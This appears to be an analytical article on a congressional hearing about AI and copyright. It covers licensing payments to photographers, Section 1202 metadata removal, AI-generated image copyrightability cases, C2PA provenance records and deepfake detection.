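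At the end of the hearing, Issa suggested another approach, in which the money might go to "the benefit of the copyright industry as a whole" even if nobody could attribute a particular use to a single artist. Congress would need to create that remedy. It would resemble the foreign levies that ASCRL already distributes and share their weakness of paying people for being in the trade and making a claim rather than for the use of their own pictures.

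### What photographers might earn

Callison-Burch told Ross that if everyone shared the money by volume, "everyone gets a check for two cents". He was talking about text, and each payment would depend on the size of the fund and how much the person contributed. For example, a $100 million fund spread over a trillion words would pay a hundredth of a cent per word, so someone who wrote a 200-word post would get two cents and a novelist with a 100,000-word book would get $10.

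As an illustration, if developers paid $100 million for the 400 million images in LAION-400M, that would be 25 cents per image. A photographer with 3,000 images in the set would receive $750 before administration costs. That is more than a token payment, but it would add only 2.5 per cent to an income of $30,000 a year, and only once unless developers paid again.

| Illustrative step | Amount |
|---|---:|
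| Total fund | $100,000,000 |
| Images in the data set | 400,000,000 |
| Payment per image | $0.25 |
| Payment for 3,000 images | $750 |

The calculation assumes that the fund pays for every image, including those whose owners never file a claim. If it paid only people who claimed, as ASCRL's existing system does, 16,000 claimants would receive an average of $6,250 each, mostly for pictures taken by other people. Any collective scheme for AI would have to decide what to do with the unclaimed money, and neither Sedlik nor Irwin proposed an answer.

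Twenty-five cents an image is towards the high end of actual prices. Freepik, a stock image company, told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies for two to four cents each. At that rate, 3,000 images would bring in $60 to $120 before Freepik took its share. Photobucket, a photo-hosting company, was discussing prices from five cents to a dollar per image. Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023, so one agency could bring in about $100 million, the size of the fund, in a year. Shutterstock pays contributors from a contributor fund according to how much of their work is in the data sets it sells.

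Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors covered nearly half a million books and came to about $3,000 a book before legal fees, or 12,000 times the illustrative payment for a photograph. However, Anthropic was paying to settle claims over pirated copies, not for permission to train. The law allows damages of at least $750 per work for such claims. Complete Music Update (2025) argued that the risk of such damages, combined with uncertainty about the law, gives AI companies a strong incentive to settle and take licences.

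Photographers would find that incentive harder to use. Copyright is automatic, as Sedlik told Ross, but US law generally makes timely registration a condition of those fixed damages, the remedy that produced the largest payment in the field. The settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time, and many photographers never register most of their pictures.

### Stripped metadata and Section 1202

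Cline asked Sedlik what problems arose when creators used watermarks, tags and metadata to identify works in AI training. Sedlik said the technology for identifying pictures was mature, including image recognition and steganography, which hides an identifying signal in the picture itself. But he said social media and other platforms stripped out the embedded metadata. He wanted Congress to make it illegal to remove rights metadata "even if it's not done for the purpose of infringement".

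Sedlik said that Section 1202 currently prohibits removal only if someone does it intentionally and for the purpose of inducing, enabling, concealing or facilitating infringement, which slightly misstates the law. The section forbids people to "intentionally remove or alter any copyright management information" without authority when they know that doing so "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". In a civil suit, having reasonable grounds to know is enough. A photographer who sues therefore has to prove what the remover knew or had reasonable grounds to know, but not that infringement was the purpose.

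Photographers still face a heavy burden of proof. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, two property photographers sued a company whose software for estate agents had removed metadata from their pictures. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the company in 2018 because the photographers had not shown that it knew or should have known that the removal would lead to infringement. The general possibility that someone would copy an unlabelled picture was not enough. Sedlik misdescribed the test, but he was right that platforms can often remove metadata without breaking the law.

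Irwin asked for nearly the same change. His version would prohibit intentional removal without the owner's permission, even without proof that the remover knew it would assist infringement. Keeping the word "intentionally" matters because image software often drops metadata automatically when it shrinks a file. Sedlik didn't tell Cline whether he would keep the word. Venitsanopoulos records that ASCRL was already working on revisions to Section 1202 around 2021, so the idea was not a response to AI.

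Platforms have a good reason to remove some metadata, since a phone photograph can reveal where its owner lives. Sedlik's request allowed for this because it concerned rights metadata, and a platform can delete a location while keeping the photographer's name. The penalties are a bigger problem. Section 1202 violations carry damages of $2,500 to $25,000 each, and courts have generally not required copyright registration. At the minimum rate, stripping metadata from 3,000 photographs would cost $7.5 million, compared with $750 for licensing them in the example above. If Congress dropped the required link to infringement without lowering the damages, ordinary file processing could expose a company to ruinous claims.

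The change would also have a limited effect on AI training. A developer who downloads a photograph after a social media site has stripped its metadata hasn't removed anything. Section 1202 also doesn't require developers to read or follow metadata that survives.

### Labels for AI training

In October 2023, IPTC made the metadata update that Sedlik had mentioned in his opening statement, adding a "Data Mining" field developed by PLUS to its photo metadata standard. An owner can use the field to allow data mining, to prohibit it, or to prohibit only AI training, only generative AI training, or everything except search engine indexing. The owner can also leave the matter unspecified or refer the reader to separate licence terms.

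The label looks like the opt-out that Sedlik had rejected five months earlier, since photographers who object can now use it to say so. His position is consistent if the label only announces a right that they already have, and if a developer must still ask about an unlabelled picture. Both conditions depend on the law. A 2019 EU directive generally lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, and for works online the reservation should be machine-readable. In Europe, a "prohibited" label can therefore work as a real opt-out, and a photographer who leaves the field blank can lose control. Callison-Burch cited the directive as an example of countries legalising this kind of copying, but didn't mention that owners could opt out.

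In the United States the label has no such settled effect. It might help show that a developer knew the owner objected, but it wouldn't defeat a good fair use defence. It also doesn't cover copies that were already on the web in 2023. The label is lost when a platform strips a file's metadata, which gave Sedlik another reason to want Section 1202 changed.

### Metadata suits and bills in Congress

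Claims under Section 1202 have had mixed results against AI companies. In November 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story because Raw Story had shown no concrete injury. Another judge in the same court let The Intercept, another news site, proceed with a claim that OpenAI had removed copyright information from The Intercept's articles. In California, the judge in the artists' case against Stability AI and Midjourney dismissed their metadata claims in August 2024. Programmers suing over GitHub's coding assistant lost similar claims because its output was not identical to their code, but the judge allowed them to appeal on that point.

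*Kadrey v. Meta* bears most directly on Sedlik's proposal. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from their books to hide its use of them. In June 2025, Judge Chhabria decided that the training was fair use and rejected this claim too, because there was no infringement for the removal to conceal. Under the amendment that Sedlik and Irwin wanted, that reasoning would no longer apply, and a developer could owe damages for the missing notices even if it won on fair use.

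Members of Congress have introduced bills that cover parts of what Sedlik asked for. In April 2024, Schiff, who had questioned the witnesses at the hearing, proposed requiring developers to send the Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. His bill would not have required permission or payment. Senator Peter Welch's TRAIN Act, which he reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners subpoena training records if they believed in good faith that a developer had used their work. That same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that came closer to Sedlik's main demand. It would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted works without express prior consent.

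The COPIED Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell and others reintroduced in April 2025, comes nearest to combining his two requests. It would restrict the removal of information about a work's origin and prohibit AI training on works that carry such information unless the owner consents. None of these bills appears to have become law. The House subcommittee, whose name now includes artificial intelligence, held another hearing on the subject on 30 June 2026. The introduction to *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators* (2026) describes AI companies as still using creators' work "without consent or compensation".

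## Copyright in AI-generated images and proof of an image's origin

Sedlik asked Congress to keep denying copyright to pictures that a machine makes from a prompt. He said AI developers treated photographers as "mere button pushers" and drew "a false equivalency" between the creativity of using a camera and that of writing a prompt.

### The camera and the prompt

Sedlik based his argument on the number of choices a photographer makes. According to the House Judiciary Committee record, he said photographers decide what to include, where to put it in the frame, and how light, shade, colour and texture work together. He said they also control perspective and focus, and choose when to take the picture. His written statement, published by American Photographic Artists, also lists the choice of vantage point and of natural or artificial lighting.

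Sedlik said much less about what a prompt lacks, but an example makes the argument clearer. If someone asks an image generator for an old guitarist in a smoky club, the generator determines the man's face, his pose, the angle of the light and the viewpoint. A longer prompt can specify all of these, but the image may not follow every detail. The generator also starts from random noise, so the same prompt can produce many different images.

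Johnson asked the three creators how long a work takes. Sedlik said he plans and controls every aspect of a photograph, starting with free association and sketches and then running tests, which can take weeks, months or more than a year. He added that a photojournalist may make thousands of decisions in a second. Johnson then asked him to compare this with generative AI. Sedlik replied, "So, the same goes for AI. There's the full spectrum", but Johnson interrupted to ask how it felt to have his work used without permission. Sedlik answered that question first and had just returned to "the creative process" when Johnson moved on to Navarro.

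Nobody can know how he would have finished, but he seems to have been about to say that some people contribute far more of themselves to AI work than others. That would fit his written concession that people should own the original expression they build on AI output. In the written statement, he also limits his objection to prompting "in the manner employed today", so better tools could change the answer. He left that limit out of his opening remarks, which made his position sound more absolute than it was.

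Sedlik set a painstaking professional against someone typing a line of text, which weakens his comparison. A tourist who photographs a bridge with a phone makes very few of the choices he listed but normally gets copyright in the snapshot, while a prompter may work for days and get none in the image. The better defence of his position is that the tourist's choices determine what the picture shows, while the prompter's instructions may not, even if there are many.

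### How the other witnesses differed

All five witnesses accepted that copyright requires some human authorship, but they disagreed about how much is required and how often people using AI would contribute enough.

Damle told Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, that an AI image generator is like a camera, which records the image while the photographer adjusts the settings and chooses the framing. He thought an image should be copyrightable "to some degree" if a person exercised similar control while going back and forth with an AI system. His examples were someone who reworks a generated image by hand and someone who has the AI change a picture of their own. Sedlik's written concession covers at least the first example, so the two men disagreed less than the camera comparison suggests.

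Callison-Burch told Lieu that the Copyright Office's March 2023 guidance was "ill-advised" because, he said, it denied copyright to works that made substantive use of generative AI. The guidance was less strict than that, since it allowed copyright in the human parts of such works. His written testimony was more cautious. It called the guidance "somewhat unclear" about works made jointly by a person and AI, and said the human author should probably own them.

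Irwin opposed any copyright protection for AI-generated works. In his written statement, he said that Congress should amend the Copyright Act to rule out non-human authorship if courts ever granted such protection. Irwin argued that AI works would dilute the market, but denying them copyright might not prevent that. It gives a film studio that wants to own its score a reason to hire a composer, but a shop that needs background music may be happy with a track nobody owns.

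### Oscar Wilde and *Zarya of the Dawn*

Fitzgerald had opened his questions with *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, the Supreme Court's 1884 decision on copyright in photographs. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a lithography company sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. Mondaq's *Part 2 AI Copyrightability* recounts that the Court disagreed because Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume, and made other creative decisions.

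Both sides can use the case. Damle's side can argue that the Court recognized a person as an author even though he used a new machine. Sedlik's side can answer that Sarony won because of particular visual choices, much like the ones Sedlik described to Johnson. The Copyright Office also relies on the decision for its rule that authors must be human, according to *The Copyright Office and the First AI Reports* (2025). But the justices were not considering AI, and they expressly left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without Sarony's artistry, would qualify for copyright. Later courts protected ordinary photographs too, which makes the tourist's snapshot a difficult example for Sedlik.

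The newer precedent concerned *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book that Kris Kashtanova had illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. In February 2023 the Copyright Office let Kashtanova keep copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual images. Fitzgerald noted that the Office had compared a person writing prompts to a client who hires an artist, and asked Damle whether it had decided correctly. Damle said yes, but wrongly described the case as an extreme one in which the human provided only "a simple one-sentence prompt". Kashtanova had described using hundreds or thousands of prompts to get the pictures right, so the Office had already refused protection for images made through something close to the back-and-forth process that Damle thought deserved it.

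### The law since the hearing

The U.S. Copyright Office set out its position more fully in January 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The report concluded that existing law could handle these questions and that authors who use AI as an aid can still hold copyright. It also found that, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology", prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result for copyright.

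One of the Office's examples was a prompt for a cat in glasses smoking a pipe. The generator followed some of the instructions and ignored others, including a request for a highly detailed wooden setting. It also chose the cat's breed and size and added a newspaper in human hands, according to Bounding Into Comics' *US Copyright Office Declares Generative AI Can't Be Protected by Copyright*. The Office saw further evidence that the user lacks control in the variety of pictures one prompt can produce. Rewriting the prompt many times doesn't earn the user copyright, because US copyright law protects original expression, not effort. By the same reasoning, Sedlik has copyright in a photograph because of the decisions he makes while working on it, even if the work takes months.

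A person can still hold copyright in part of an AI-assisted picture. Sookman (2025) explains in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* that copyright can protect a human's selection, arrangement or modification of AI output. An artist who feeds in a drawing keeps copyright in whatever parts of it remain visible in the result. The day after publishing its report, the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had repeatedly selected areas of a generated image for the software to fill in again. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the AI-made pieces. This is close to the rule in Sedlik's written statement.

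Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, sought copyright in an image and named his AI system as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, holding that a human being must be the author. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*), which left the ruling in place without making it a national precedent. The appeals court didn't decide how much a human must contribute to an image for it to be copyrighted, because Thaler had listed no human author.

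*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado, raises that question. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney and won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he says he used more than 600 prompts and argues, citing *Burrow-Giles*, that his use of AI was no different from using a camera.

The U.S. Copyright Office replied in January 2026 that supplying ideas and choosing his favourite result did not make Allen the author of the image. In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Office also said it would have registered his later Photoshop changes if he had disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, but he refused. The disclaimer would have been a significant loss for him, since anyone could then have copied the underlying image. The Office added that it had registered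 thousands of works made using AI, up from the hundreds it reported a year earlier, so its rule has not prevented AI users from registering their work.

A ruling for Allen would undercut Sedlik's claim that prompting is categorically different from photography, though the judge could send the application back on narrower grounds. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) noted that the case was still undecided in July 2026, and no decision appears to have followed.

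### Issa's trillions of songs

At the end of the hearing, Issa warned that someone could use computers to generate tens or hundreds of trillions of songs and pictures, claim copyright in all of them, and then accuse human creators of copying. He thought the witnesses had not had time to discuss this threat. He asked all of them to respond and held the record open for five days. The printed record lists no reply from Sedlik or the other four witnesses.

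Sedlik's testimony implies that if machine output has no copyright, the person who generated it has nothing to sue over. Infringement also requires copying, so a photographer who has never seen a generated picture does not infringe by taking a similar one. The picture's existence among trillions of others would be poor evidence that the photographer had seen it.

In 2020, two programmers, Damien Riehl and Noah Rubin, tried something similar for the opposite purpose. They generated every 12-note melody that can be made from eight pitches, ignoring rhythm, and gave up any rights in the results to discourage lawsuits over short tunes. There are about 68.7 billion (8^12) such melodies. Generating every possible picture would be far harder, because even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 dots has 2^1,024 possible versions, a number with 309 digits.

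A dishonest claimant could still hide the use of AI and claim to have made the images. The Copyright Office relies largely on what applicants tell it, and a weak claim can be expensive to fight. Issa's worry is more serious for patents, which he also mentioned, because independent invention is generally no defence to infringement.

### What C2PA records

Adam Schiff of California asked how disinformation could harm artists. Sedlik pointed to the C2PA, which he called "a very important initiative" and identified as the Content Authenticity Initiative. He said its backers had found a way to track any changes made to an image, which would let people trust news photographs.

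Sedlik had conflated two organisations. Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote labelling images with their history. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to write the technical standard. When Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat, asked for details, Sedlik more accurately described a consortium that stores information about edits inside the image.

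Under the standard, a participating camera or program records where the image came from and what has happened to it. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data, and digitally signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature against a certificate that identifies the signer, and recalculate the hash to see whether the image still matches. When a participating editing program changes the image, it adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

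The standard does not track every change to an image, although Sedlik told Schiff that it tracks "any changes". If someone swaps a head using ordinary software and leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches, but the mismatch doesn't show what changed. The forger can also delete the record. A missing record proves nothing, because a platform that strips metadata may have deleted it by accident, and most genuine photographs never had one.

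A valid record can show that a certain camera signed a picture, but not that the scene was real, because somebody may have staged it or photographed a screen. It also does not establish who owns the copyright. The signature is only as reliable as the device that made it. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for its cameras after a user got a camera to sign an image from another source.

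Adoption has grown since the hearing. Later in 2023, Leica released the first camera with the system built in. OpenAI began adding the records to its generated images in 2024, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have attached them to every photograph by default since 2025. But when *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight online platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. That month, California passed a law that will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing such records where it is technically feasible to keep them, starting in January 2027. The law would give photographers part of what Sedlik wanted from his proposed change to Section 1202.

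### Detecting an image without a record

Ivey asked about police body cameras, whose footage can decide whether somebody goes to jail, and whether anyone could recognise a wholly AI-generated video that carried no label. Sedlik said that police cameras embed time codes, which can show whether anyone has removed a section. This doesn't help identify a forgery, which can have its own time code. Sedlik said detection was "at the experimental phase", though he expected something in the very near future. Callison-Burch thought experts could probably still find flaws in carelessly made fakes, but that this would get harder.

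People are not good at telling AI-generated images from real ones. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers reported in 2025, more than 12,500 participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They did worst on landscapes. Microsoft's detection software scored above 95 per cent on the same kind of pictures, but detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar material. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real and fake media that had circulated online, the scores of leading open-source image detectors were 45 per cent lower than on older tests.

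When fakes are rare, even a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time can flag more genuine photographs than fake ones. If 100 of 10,000 photographs are fake and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds, it would catch 95 fakes but also flag 495 genuine photographs, so about five out of six flagged photographs would be genuine. A photojournalist whose work is wrongly flagged could lose a sale or their reputation.

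Invisible watermarks are a more reliable way to identify the origin of some images. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a signal in pictures made with Google's generators, and Google's software can check for it later. Finding the signal is good evidence that AI made or edited the picture, but its absence is weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because a forger may have used another company's generator or one with no watermark.

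Courts can consider evidence beyond the image itself. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a video must produce enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. That evidence can include testimony from the officer who wore the camera and logs showing who handled the file. For Ivey's body cameras, those logs and a digital signature made at the moment of recording are a better safeguard than software that checks the footage afterwards.
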